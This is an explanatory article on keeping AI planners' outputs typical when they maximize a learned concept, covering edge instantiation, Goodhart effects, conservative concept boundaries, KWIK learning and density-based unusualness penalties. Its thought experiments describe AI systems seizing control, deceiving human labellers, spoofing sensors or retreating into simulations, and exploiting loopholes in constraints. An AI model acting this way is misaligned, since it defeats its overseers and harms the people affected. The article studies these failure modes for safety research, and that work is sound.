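# Keeping plans typical when maximizing a learned concept

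## A planner that maximizes a learned concept, and what "typical" can mean

A typicality constraint is a rule that makes a planning system prefer plans resembling some reference set, such as the examples in its training data or the things a trusted person would ordinarily do. AI safety researchers propose such rules for systems that search through many possible plans, score each one with a learned function, and carry out the plan with the highest score. Because the learned function only approximates what the designers want, a thorough search may find a plan that scores extremely well but that the designers would hate. Researchers hope that such a plan will also be strange, so that the constraint will exclude it.

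### The planner and its detector

Much of the discussion concerns "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose algorithms would work on the same principles as those of the human brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies it, describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. A model-based reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour to get more reward, and it also learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarizes Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which models the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work, and a steering subsystem, which in his account supplies the innate drives. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the reward function.

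The world model in such a system is a huge learned web of associations. It contains a pattern of activity for each concept the system has learned, such as "human flourishing". A concept detector, which Byrnes calls a thought assessor, gives the system's current thought, which may be a plan, a numerical score for how well it fits the concept. The planner generates a candidate thought, uses the score as the thought's valence (roughly, its appeal), keeps or drops the thought accordingly, and tries another.

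Byrnes sketches how one might build a detector for human flourishing. The AGI watches many online videos while people label them second by second, marking good examples of flourishing and moments when someone says the words "human flourishing". The designers train the detector on those labels, freeze it, and then run the AGI with reward in proportion to how strongly each thought activates the detector. Early on, the detector might respond to people saying the words rather than to flourishing itself, and Byrnes would want the designers to check for that by studying the system's internals. He is still fairly optimistic that engineers could get this far.

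Byrnes worries more about what happens after the training has worked. "Human flourishing" is a fuzzy bundle of associations, and no possible future will match all of them perfectly, so a powerful planner will look for the best match available. That might mean taking over the world and forbidding society to change, because change would make the match worse. Or it might mean wiping out real people in favour of an endless modified game of *The Sims*, the household simulation. Byrnes grants that the game would probably be a bad match to human flourishing, but it would only have to be a better match than anything the AGI could feasibly arrange with actual humans. He offers these as random examples of what might happen and allows that the result might be fine.

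Byrnes thinks self-deception is a less likely route to disaster. An AGI could in principle rewire itself to falsely believe that flourishing is widespread. But a plan to rewire is itself a thought, so the present detector scores it before the AGI acts on it. A future full of false beliefs about flourishing should score badly, so the main concern is still plans that the present detector scores well.

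### Why the best-scoring plan is suspect

In *Edge instantiation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the title phrase for the tendency of a strong optimizer to satisfy a goal through an extreme case that its designers would reject. His main example comes from the researcher Bill Hibbard, who proposed training an AI on pictures of smiling people and having it pursue human smiles as a way of pursuing human happiness. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently capable system would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces, because making each smile as small as possible produces the most smiles from a fixed amount of matter. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

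Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's objection that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build something that recognizes human expressions better than any living person does, and that tiny pictures of smiley faces would certainly not fool it. This is a reasonable reply to the particular example, and to some extent to worries about crude detectors generally. But a recognizer can be accurate on the faces people have seen and labelled and still give almost any score to objects nobody has labelled, and a planner with new powers can produce such objects. Hibbard's confidence therefore depends on how the recognizer generalizes beyond its data, which is the point in dispute.

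Capping the score doesn't obviously help either. Suppose a planner scores 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Yudkowsky points out that a planner maximizing expected score would still prefer a 99.99% chance of success to a 99.9% chance, and might build an army of helpers to keep refilling the cauldron in case something removed the water. He presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced systems, and the cauldron is a thought experiment that doesn't show how often a real planner would behave this way.

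A second, more statistical argument is that any learned detector makes mistakes, so choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans whose score is too high as well as plans whose true value is high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their smallest illustration, which the entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 1 and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, so the analyst should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85, even though each estimate is unbiased.

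The damage is much greater when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a planner picks the highest-scoring of forty plans, and the errors in the detector's scores are random with mean zero. Thirty plans resemble the labelled examples. Each has a true value of 10, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are unlike anything in the data. Each has a true value of 0, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 10. The best score averages about 12 among the familiar plans and about 15 among the unfamiliar ones, and an unfamiliar plan wins roughly seven times in ten. The winning plan's score averages about 16, but its true value averages about 3, compared with 7.5 for a plan picked at random.

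The article *Goodhart's Curse* gives a harsher example of the same kind, in which five actions are worth $10 each and five lose $20 each. The estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the first group and $100 for the second. A planner that chooses the action with the highest estimate picks a losing one about nine times in ten. The article's name combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

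Of the forty plans, the highest-scoring familiar one has a score about 2 above its value. This overestimate does no harm, because every familiar plan is equally good. The loss comes from choosing a plan from an unfamiliar region, where the score no longer tracks the value. Writers on the subject call this the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A relation that held among ordinary cases breaks down where the score is very high, because very high scores mostly occur in unusual circumstances.

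Maximizing a proxy doesn't always harm the intended goal. If score and true value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the highest-scoring option still has the highest expected true value, as *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges. The article adds that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe recent attempts to separate the cases where optimizing a proxy helps the intended goal from those where it harms it.

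Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy: the planner starts with a prior for how good options usually are and discounts each estimate according to its noise. This works well in the forty-plan case, provided the planner has the right noise level for each plan's score. If some noise levels are wrong, a wide search will tend to find the plans they belong to. A typicality constraint can be seen as a rougher version of this remedy that uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for noise.

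### Typical in what respect?

Calling a plan typical requires specifying which of its parts or consequences is being compared with the reference set. There are at least four candidates: the instance of the concept that the plan produces, the wider outcome, the sequence of actions, and the AI's internal state while it plans.

*Conservative concept*, an article on how to draw narrow boundaries around a learned category, uses the standard test case, in which an AGI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The AGI could buy ingredients at a shop and cook them, or it could build nanomachinery that assembles the burrito from raw matter. Suppose the nanomachinery works perfectly and produces an ordinary bean burrito. A test applied only to the burrito would accept it as typical, but a test applied to the sequence of actions would reject the plan, because nobody has ever made a burrito that way.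 Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* therefore treats conservative planning, which means choosing plans that resemble familiar ones, as a separate problem related to conservative concepts.

Even testing the instance requires choosing what to compare. Two burritos can look identical in photographs although one contains botulinum toxin, so both pass if the test compares images. *Conservative concept* therefore argues for comparing the causes of the images, which are the physical burritos as the AI's world model represents them. This makes the test more relevant but also more dependent on the world model being right.

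The outcome is broader than the instance, because it includes the burrito and everything else the plan leaves behind, such as a kitchen containing working nanomachines. A plan can produce typical instances and still have a very atypical outcome. *Conservative concept* considers an AI that counts only smiles on real human heads experiencing pleasure, and produces them only by familiar means. It might give people heroin and breed more people by ordinary pregnancy. Every smile is then a recognizable human smile and every step is something humans already do, yet the resulting world is like nothing in the training data. The article presents this as an improvement on molecular smiley faces, and it is, but it is still not good enough.

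Typicality could also be judged from the AI's own state. A system might show signs of strain when it considers a plan far from its experience. For instance, several detectors that normally agree might start to diverge. Byrnes has suggested monitoring for signs like these. Whether they appear depends on what is strange to the AI, which may differ from what is strange to its designers. An AGI that has spent years on nanotechnology could plan the nanomachine burrito without any sign of confusion. It might also show strong internal conflict over a plan to cook with shop ingredients, because it has some reason to suspect that something is wrong with the beans.

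None of these tests implies the others. Requiring plans to pass all of them is stricter, but it also rules out more plans that are unusual because they are better, and an AGI that can do only what people already do would be much less useful.

### Penalties, thresholds and limits on a distribution

Suppose a designer has chosen what to compare and how to measure unusualness. Let s(x) be the detector's score for plan x, and let u(x) be how unusual x is. With a penalty, the planner maximizes s(x) − λu(x), where the constant λ is the amount subtracted from the score for each unit of unusualness. With a threshold, the planner maximizes s(x) among plans whose u(x) is at most some cutoff c.

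The plan that wins under a penalty would also win under a threshold set at that plan's level of unusualness, but the two methods can behave differently when the set of options changes. In the forty-plan example, subtracting 20 points from each unfamiliar plan's score makes an unfamiliar plan win less than one time in a hundred. But if the planner searches ten thousand unfamiliar plans instead of ten, with the same noise, the best of their scores averages about 38 before the penalty, and an unfamiliar plan wins almost every time even after it. A threshold avoids this problem because it excludes plans that are too unusual, however high they score. However, u(x) may be wrong. If it rates one unfamiliar plan in a thousand as familiar, ten of the ten thousand pass the threshold, and the planner again chooses a worthless plan seven times in ten.

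The remaining form constrains the planner's behaviour as a whole. The planner chooses probabilities over plans, and the limit caps how far those probabilities may depart from a reference distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) discusses the version used for language models. Developers train a model by reinforcement learning against a reward that is learned from human feedback and always contains some error. They commonly keep the model near its original behaviour by limiting the KL divergence, an average log-ratio between the new probabilities and the old, often with a penalty rather than a hard cap. Quantilizers, which sample at random from the best-scoring fraction of a reference distribution, belong to the same family. A limit of this kind restricts how much more often the planner may choose plans that the reference distribution allows, but it doesn't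 forbid any of them. A terrible plan can therefore remain possible if its probability is small enough.

All three forms warrant caution because the planner might find a bad extreme that still passes as typical. In one version of Yudkowsky's cauldron story, the designers foresee that the AI might flood the workshop, so they forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI builds small helpers within that limit, the helpers build more helpers, and the workshop floods anyway. Typicality constraints are meant to work better than a ban on one extreme because they exclude strangeness in general, including kinds the designers never thought of. *Conservative concept* suggests that the notion may be simple enough to have no loopholes, but warns that a strong planner might still find a dangerous instance within whatever the constraint permits.

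Most available experiments study systems quite unlike the one Byrnes describes, and he doubts that reassuring results from language models apply to it. He argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which keeps them close to human behaviour but makes them somewhat less capable, whereas a brain-like AGI would find its own ways to obtain reward. His objection is weaker against experiments that train a language model to maximize a learned reward, because these include both an optimizer and an imperfect detector, even if the world model and long-range planning differ.

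## Concept boundaries that accept only well-supported instances

A designer can also build the constraint into the concept detector. The system then learns a narrow concept from the start, and a strange plan fails because its result doesn't count as an instance. In *Conservative concept*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a version in which the system draws a simple boundary that contains the positive examples and as little else as possible.

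### A number game

Suppose someone has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it, and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. Yudkowsky gives four rules that fit these examples. An optimizer that has to produce a member of the set will usually have another aim, such as making the number as large as possible, and the rule determines how far it can pursue that aim.

| Rule | Members from 1 to 100 | Largest member | Member with the most divisors |
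|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | no limit | no limit |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 19 | 15 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19 | all tie |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 19 | all tie |

A learner that prefers simple rules would settle on all odd numbers. That rule also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which Yudkowsky compares to the molecule-sized smiley faces because they have the property the rule mentions but are otherwise quite unlike 3 and 19. Limiting the rule to the range between the smallest and largest confirmed numbers excludes them. But a search for some other property can still find an unusual case, such as 15, which has four divisors while every confirmed number has two. Accepting only primes in that range excludes 15 and still lets the optimizer produce 7, 11 and 17, which are new. Accepting only the confirmed numbers is the safest rule, but it is useless because the optimizer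 can never produce anything it hasn't already seen.

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but one way to write the trade-off is to give each rule that fits every known answer a penalty equal to its complexity plus μ times the count of numbers it accepts between 1 and 100. Suppose the four rules have complexities of 1, 3, 4 and 10 (invented figures). The rule that accepts all odd numbers then has the lowest penalty when μ is below about 0.05. From there to 0.5, the lowest is the odd numbers from 3 to 19, followed by the primes up to μ = 2 and the bare list above that. The degree of conservatism therefore depends on μ, which somebody has to choose.

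Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the same difficulty with 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest concept may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The smallest concept includes only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and the system can't copy any of those exactly. They want something in between, but they say it isn't clear what would count as reasonable, or even whether conservatism is a natural category.

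### The burrito problem

The safe-burrito task, or burrito problem, shows why a narrow concept might save the designers work. They show the AGI five burritos and five other objects. A learner that picks the simplest rule separating the two groups would not add "and not poisonous" unless some of the negative examples were poisoned burritos. If the designers include one with botulinum toxin, the AGI might still accept a burrito with ricin. If they include ricin too, it might accept one with radioactive iodine-131. They would have to think of every poison, because the planner could use any they missed.

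The positive examples already provide much of this information, because none of the five burritos contains poison. A concept that stays close to what the five have in common would exclude botulinum, ricin and iodine-131, along with poisons nobody on the project has heard of. The designers then only have to supply good examples, which is much easier than listing every way a burrito can go wrong.

Deciding whether a burrito is "close" to the examples requires a measure of similarity. A sixth burrito will differ from the first five in some respects, so the learner must treat some differences as harmless. Far less than a milligram of botulinum toxin can kill an adult, so by weight a poisoned burrito may be closer to the examples than a safe one with a different kind of bean. The boundary helps only if the AGI's world model represents a trace of toxin as a large difference.

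*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a technical post about extending human concepts to unfamiliar cases, has a harder example. A robotic surgeon finds a plan that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog would have been harmless, and nobody would mind a mirror-imaged diamond. The post argues that a system would have to know what people value in dogs to recognize that this transformation goes too far. A sufficiently narrow concept would exclude both the mirrored dog and the mirrored diamond, and excluding the diamond needlessly seems acceptable. However, someone would still have to define the concept so that mirroring counts as a difference and rotation doesn't.

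A boundary can also be too tight to use. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system may be much better at telling objects apart than at making them. If it can't obtain the exact shades of paint on the example screwdrivers, a test sensitive to every difference in shade will reject every screwdriver the system builds.

### Causes, plans and flagged steps

Photographs can't show poison, so the boundary has to go around physical burritos. This is hard because the system receives only sense data. Taylor and colleagues consider a system that should put food in a room. It learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button whenever food is there. The system could make every reading match the training examples by printing a picture of a sandwich, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person into pressing the button.

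Their tentative remedy is to compare states of the world model. The designers put a real sandwich in the room and record the state G that the system infers. The system then scores any other state S as −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖², the negative squared distance between the short lists of features that φ extracts from each state. The designers would choose features that help predict what the system would observe after various actions. Moving the camera would expose the paper picture, so the fake should be far from G even though it currently produces the same readings as a real sandwich.

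This fails if the system plugs its inputs into a simulated world where every future observation matches a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest also requiring the features to change slowly. Just before it enters the simulation, the system could still look around and find no sandwich, so that moment is far from G. Slow features would then keep the next moment far from G too. They had not formalized or tested this idea.

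Conservative planning applies the same preference to the way a plan works. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI watches people run around in a video game, then has to get a box to the end of a room. It could fly, but a conservative plan stays on the ground because the players did. Yudkowsky intends this partly as a backup for other safety measures. If the designers limit the AI's side effects but the limit has a loophole, the AI may find a plan to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars. Some step of that plan, such as taking stars apart for material, will be very different from anything in previously approved plans.

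An unusual step is sometimes better than an ordinary one. For example, making a burrito with a nanomachine might have fewer side effects than any ordinary method. Yudkowsky suggests that the planner could flag such a step and ask a person before taking it. This recovers some of the usefulness lost under a strict rule against unusual steps, but it depends on the person being able to judge the step and the AI asking the right question.

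Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates the second problem with an old machine-learning fable. A network appears to detect tanks but has learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on sunny days. If it asked the user about borderline cases, it might show patches of random pixels at middling brightness. The user would answer "not a tank" each time, and the network would learn that tanks need very bright light. It should ask whether the user meant tanks or sunshine, but to do that it would have to detect that both concepts fit the data.

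### Objections from commenters

In the discussion under Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, another version of Yudkowsky's article, a commenter asked whether the proposal is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives (items it wrongly accepts). Someone else expressed this as a loss function that weights false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives and adds a term for complexity. In reply, someone objected that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so the description leaves out how to do it when the training data are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed.

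In the number game, this loss function does not make the learner conservative. None of the four rules accepts 4, 14 or 28, so each has a false-positive rate of zero on the labelled data, and the multiplier has no effect, however large it is. The complexity term then selects the rule "all odd numbers". A conservative learner must be penalized for accepting unlabelled numbers. If the designers counted every unlabelled number as a probable negative, the commenter's loss function would be much the same as Yudkowsky's proposal.

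The thread also covers adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that fool a classifier, label them correctly and train on them. Taylor and colleagues doubted in 2016 that this would be enough, because people find many of these weird inputs hard to label and other inputs could still fool the retrained models.

Paul Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, suggested another approach, in which the system keeps a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and makes the object most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like object. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that this amounts to conservatism. If the negative examples are stale burritos and the positive ones are fresh, the system might maximize the probability by removing every trace of staleness and going on to an extreme of freshness that no real burrito has.

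Whether Christiano's rule acts like a conservative concept depends on the hypotheses in the distribution. Suppose the positive examples have freshness scores between 6 and 8, and the stale ones score below 4. The system gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that anything above 4 is a burrito, 0.3 to a range from 5 to 9, and 0.2 to a range from 6 to 8. A detector whose score rises with freshness would favour an object at 100, which has only a 0.5 chance of being a burrito. An object at 7 is certain to be one, so Christiano's rule chooses something in the familiar range. Without the two hypotheses that have upper limits, an object at 100 would be as certain to be a burrito as one at 7.

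Christiano acknowledged that his method needs a good distribution, and he thought Yudkowsky's did too. Yudkowsky agreed that the two methods might coincide if the system considered enough hypotheses. He still worried that the system might learn a model of the people who label burritos and then produce a weird object whose appearance would make them suddenly certain that it was a burrito.

Three days later Christiano (2016) questioned whether designers need to work on conservative concepts. He felt hopeless about getting an AI to generalize "burrito" in the intended way from examples alone. But if designers can run some process to judge whether an object is a burrito, they can make the AI's reward depend on the verdict. He argued that an AI able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then use it without being told to, because definite burritos reliably earn the reward.

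Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI couldn't tamper with and that knew about every poison. Christiano answered that the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the AI making the burritos. If it checks 1% of them, it can use fifty times the AI's resources on each check, which increases the total resources used by about half. He wasn't sure of this, and he called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem in his approach.

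Christiano's argument is good for a system that keeps learning from a judge. It is much weaker for the brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sketch, because the designers freeze the flourishing detector after training it. No judge corrects the detector's mistakes after that, so any caution has to be in the detector before it is frozen.

### Formal relatives of the proposal

One-class classification learns a category from positive examples alone. In a common form, the learner looks for the smallest region that contains a fixed share of the examples. The result depends on which shapes are allowed. If only unbroken ranges of whole numbers are allowed, the smallest range containing 3, 5, 13 and 19 runs from 3 to 19, so it includes 4 and 14 even if they don't belong to the category. Learning a conservative concept would also use negative examples to exclude such numbers.

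In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) describes another approach, in which a classifier can reject an input instead of labeling it. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, then for a target accuracy of 1 − ε the best rule would be to reject any input whose most likely label had a probability below 1 − ε. But a classifier's probabilities are least trustworthy on strange inputs, which it can label with very high confidence.

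The post *Conservative classifiers* derives a rule for when a system should trust a classifier. Let p_train(x) be the probability of input x in training and p_test(x) the probability that the system expects to meet it next. The system trusts the classifier on x with probability min(1, d·p_train(x)/p_test(x)) and otherwise asks a person, where d caps the expected loss from the classifier's errors. The rule doesn't use the classifier's confidence. A classifier can perform well on average in training and still make a disastrous error on one rare input, and the rarer the input, the larger that error could be. If a plan made up one in 1,000 training cases and a planner now proposes it half the time, then with d = 5 the system trusts the classifier on it only 1% of the time.

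This approach suits an optimizer that keeps proposing the same few plans. But the system still occasionally relies on the classifier for any input that had some chance of appearing in training, which the post calls worrying. And if the data include dates, every new input will look unfamiliar.

A stricter rule keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and accepts an item only if all of them accept it. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept in roughly this way, as the set of unambiguously positive instances. In the number game with all four rules as hypotheses, this accepts only 3, 5, 13 and 19, because the bare list excludes everything else. Removing the bare list adds 7, 11 and 17, and removing the primes rule as well adds 9 and 15. If the only hypothesis left is "all odd numbers", 9⁹⁹⁹ is acceptable again.

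Banning the bare list isn't enough, because other rules can have the same effect. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19 that don't end in 1 or 7" also fits all seven answers. It excludes 7, 11 and 17, and the primes rule excludes 9 and 15, so only the four known members satisfy both rules.

If every possible set of numbers is a hypothesis, then for any new number, at least one consistent hypothesis will exclude it, so the system can never accept a new number. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* makes this point about fully general learners, which can't learn a concept until they have seen every possible example. It describes 48 kinds of day and a restricted list of 325 concepts. If each labelled day eliminates about half of the remaining concepts, nine days are enough. Without the restriction, there would be about 280 trillion concepts, and the learner would need to see all 48 kinds of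 day.

KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", turns agreement among hypotheses into a procedure with a guarantee. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that starts with a class of hypotheses H, one of which is the true function. At each step an adversary picks an input, and the learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it observes the answer, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in a run must be within ε of the truth. The learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and this limit is ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H.

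If H is finite and the answers contain no noise, the learner can predict whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree and ask whenever they don't. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions. With the four rules of the number game, it would have to ask about the number 7. If the answer is yes, that eliminates the bare list. The learner would then have to ask about the number 9, and if the answer is no, only the primes rule remains.

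The guarantee holds for any inputs, including those that a planner finds by searching for extremes. Ordinary statistical guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and such a search violates that assumption. But the KWIK guarantee holds only if the true concept is in H. If the person were thinking of the primes from 3 to 19 except 11, the learner would get the same two answers and then accept 11 without asking. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables. The concept of "human flourishing" is unlikely to be in any of those classes.

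A planner needs less than KWIK learning requires, because it doesn't have to classify everything correctly. Suppose an item belongs to a concept when several of its n yes-or-no features have particular values. Li and colleagues note that the number of questions a KWIK learner may have to ask grows exponentially with n. A learner that may answer "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, all of which are good items that it rejects. A planner can miss some good plans if it still has others to choose from.

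### Danger inside the boundary

Even a good boundary encloses many things, and the planner chooses among them. For example, the amount of each ingredient in a burrito could fall within the range of the examples, while the combination is one nobody has tried. Yudkowsky says that if designers rely on conservatism to prevent disaster, it must have no loopholes of this kind.

Yudkowsky suggests two possible repairs. The first is to use the flags again, so that the AI refers unusual steps and unusual expected results to a person before it acts. The second is to treat an instance as exceptional, and therefore not conservative, if it is the only acceptable one with some special property that the optimizer is looking for. In the number game, a search for the most divisors among the odd numbers from 3 to 19 finds 15. The repair would exclude 15 as the unique winner, and then 9 for the same reason.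 The remaining numbers are all primes, which tie, so the process stops at a sensible place. But if the search is for the largest number, there are no ties, and the repair removes 19, then 17, then 15, and so on until nothing is left. Yudkowsky also foresees a related problem: any event the AI plans is special simply because the AI planned it.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a more basic doubt in response to ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to find out what a predictive model knows when the future it shows people looks good but is actually bad. The standard example is whether a diamond is still in its vault. The post calls a system conservative if it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and helpful if it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones that people can label. A system that memorizes its examples and refuses everything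 else is conservative but not helpful.

According to the post, probably no method can guarantee both from a limited set of examples. If one could, the designers could repeatedly add its new answers to the training data and rerun it. The concept would eventually extend to cases that depend on human values, even though the original examples contained no information about those values. The post doesn't prove that such a method is impossible, and some commenters objected that treating guesses as labels creates the problem.

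One commenter replied that it is enough for a system to answer the easy cases and some of the hard but unambiguous ones, and call the rest ambiguous. A planner meant to keep a diamond safe can then steer towards a future where the diamond is clearly safe, without anyone having to decide whether a diamond taken apart into molecules and put back together is still the same diamond.

This seems right, and it removes the need for a complete boundary. But the system still has to recognize which cases are ambiguous, and the mirrored dog would look clearly healthy to anyone who had never heard of molecular handedness. The post's discussion also covers training several systems and accepting only what all of them accept. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes.

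Aiming for clear cases is also easier for burritos than for human flourishing. There are plenty of ordinary burritos to make, but almost any plan that changes the world a great deal will lead to a future that doesn't count as flourishing under at least one reasonable account of it.

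## Measuring how unusual a plan is: density, novelty and typical sets

Designers who don't want a hard boundary can use a penalty instead, which requires a number for how unusual each plan is. The usual choice is based on probability density, which is the probability per unit of volume that a model assigns to a point. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, add such a term to a planner for simulated robots, because the planner's predictions are less reliable for unfamiliar sequences of movements. With a concept detector in place of their predicted reward, the objective is

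J(x) = s(x) + α log p(x)

where s(x) is again the detector's score, p(x) is the density of x under a model of the reference plans, and α sets how much density counts. The measure of unusualness is therefore −log p(x). When α is 1, a plan with a tenth of its rival's density needs about 2.3 more points from the detector to win.

In practice, Boney and colleagues add up the log-densities of short stretches of a plan instead of modelling the whole plan at once. A plan made of familiar stretches can therefore score well even if nobody has combined them that way before. The plan to produce smiles with heroin and ordinary pregnancies would probably score well, because people already take each of its steps.

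### Five kinds of score

Some models compute p(x) explicitly. An autoregressive model breaks the input into pieces and multiplies the probability of each piece given the ones before it. A normalizing flow turns the input into simple random noise through a series of reversible steps, then computes the input's density from the noise's density and how much the steps stretch or squeeze space.

An energy-based model learns a function E(x) that should be low for familiar inputs, and defines the density as p(x) = e^(−E(x))/Z. The constant Z is the total of e^(−E(x)) over every possible input, which is usually infeasible to compute. But Z is the same for every plan, so a planner can ignore it and maximize s(x) − αE(x). However, training has to raise the energy of inputs outside the data, and unfamiliar inputs in regions it never reaches may keep a low energy.

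In much of the literature on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognizing inputs unlike the training data, the "energy score" is computed from an ordinary classifier. It is −log Σ e^(f_k(x)), where f_k(x) is the classifier's raw output for class k, and it is low when at least one class gets strong support. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that such scores reflect how sure the classifier is about which known label to assign. A classifier can confidently label an unfamiliar object, such as a dog, as a truck, or be unsure about a familiar but ambiguous picture.

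An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an input is unlike the training data. Boney and colleagues train a denoising autoencoder to remove random noise added to past trajectories. They subtract ‖g(x) − x‖² from the planner's objective, where g(x) is the denoised version of x. In theory, the optimal g moves each point by σ² times the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The error therefore measures the steepness of the log-density rather than its height. It is zero at a peak, but also halfway between two identical round clusters of examples, where there may be no data.

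Distance scores measure how far x is from the nearest reference examples or the nearest class mean, without using a density model. They usually measure this distance between features, the numbers a trained network computes just before its output. The squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean μ is (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), where z is the feature vector for x and Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. This gives more weight to deviations in directions where the examples vary little.

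These distances depend on which features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance barely distinguished the dogs from the training classes, with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC here is the chance that a random dog picture gets a larger distance than a random picture from the training classes, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the network's features for dogs were close to those for cats.

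Li and colleagues also tried choosing the features with hindsight, using larger networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Keeping only the feature directions that worked best for detecting a particular foreign dataset raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, directions chosen for one foreign dataset made the distance worse at detecting two others. To choose directions this way, designers would have to know in advance what kind of strange plan to expect, and they want a general constraint because they don't know that.

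The remaining option is to measure disagreement between detectors. The designers train several detectors from different random starting points and penalize plans on which the scores vary, or use a pessimistic score, such as the lowest that any detector gives. This seems closer to what a planner needs than density does, because an unfamiliar plan is only a problem if the detector is wrong about it. In the forty-plan example, independent detectors would disagree widely about the ten unfamiliar plans, which would reveal the noise in their scores. But like any test based on agreement, this fails if all the detectors are wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues list ensembles of models among the repairs that don't resolve their basic objection.

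### The densest plan resembles no sample

Even a perfect density model is a flawed guide for planners, which is easiest to see in a normal distribution. Suppose each plan has 1,000 features, and among the reference plans every feature independently follows a standard normal distribution. The log-density of a plan x is then a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is highest at the centre, where every feature is exactly average.

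Almost no samples lie near the centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so its distance is about √1000, or 31.6. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7, and fewer than one sample in a million comes within 28. Yet the density at the centre is about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at an average sample, a difference of about 500 nats in log-density (a nat is the unit of log-probability when logarithms are natural). Samples are rare near the centre because there is so little space there. The amount of space at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 31.6. The thin shell at that distance is this distribution's typical set, the region that contains nearly all samples.

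Rewarding a planner for density moves its plans away from the shell. Suppose the detector's score rises by 3α for each unit of the first feature and doesn't depend on the others. J(x) is then highest when the first feature is 3 and the other 999 are exactly 0. Such a plan is somewhat extreme in the one respect the detector measures and more average in every other respect than any real plan. This may be harmless if the features are quantities of salt and beans, but if they are the temperaments of a thousand people in a flourishing society, the densest outcome is one where everyone has the same temperament.

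Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found similar points in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They steered generation towards high density and got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on how much noise remained when the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons. In a test on small photographs, every steered image had a higher density than all the ordinary samples they compared it with. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density too, and the density estimates for faces had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by compressed file size. For these models, adding a density term to the objective would largely reward a lack of detail.

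### Foreign images with higher likelihood

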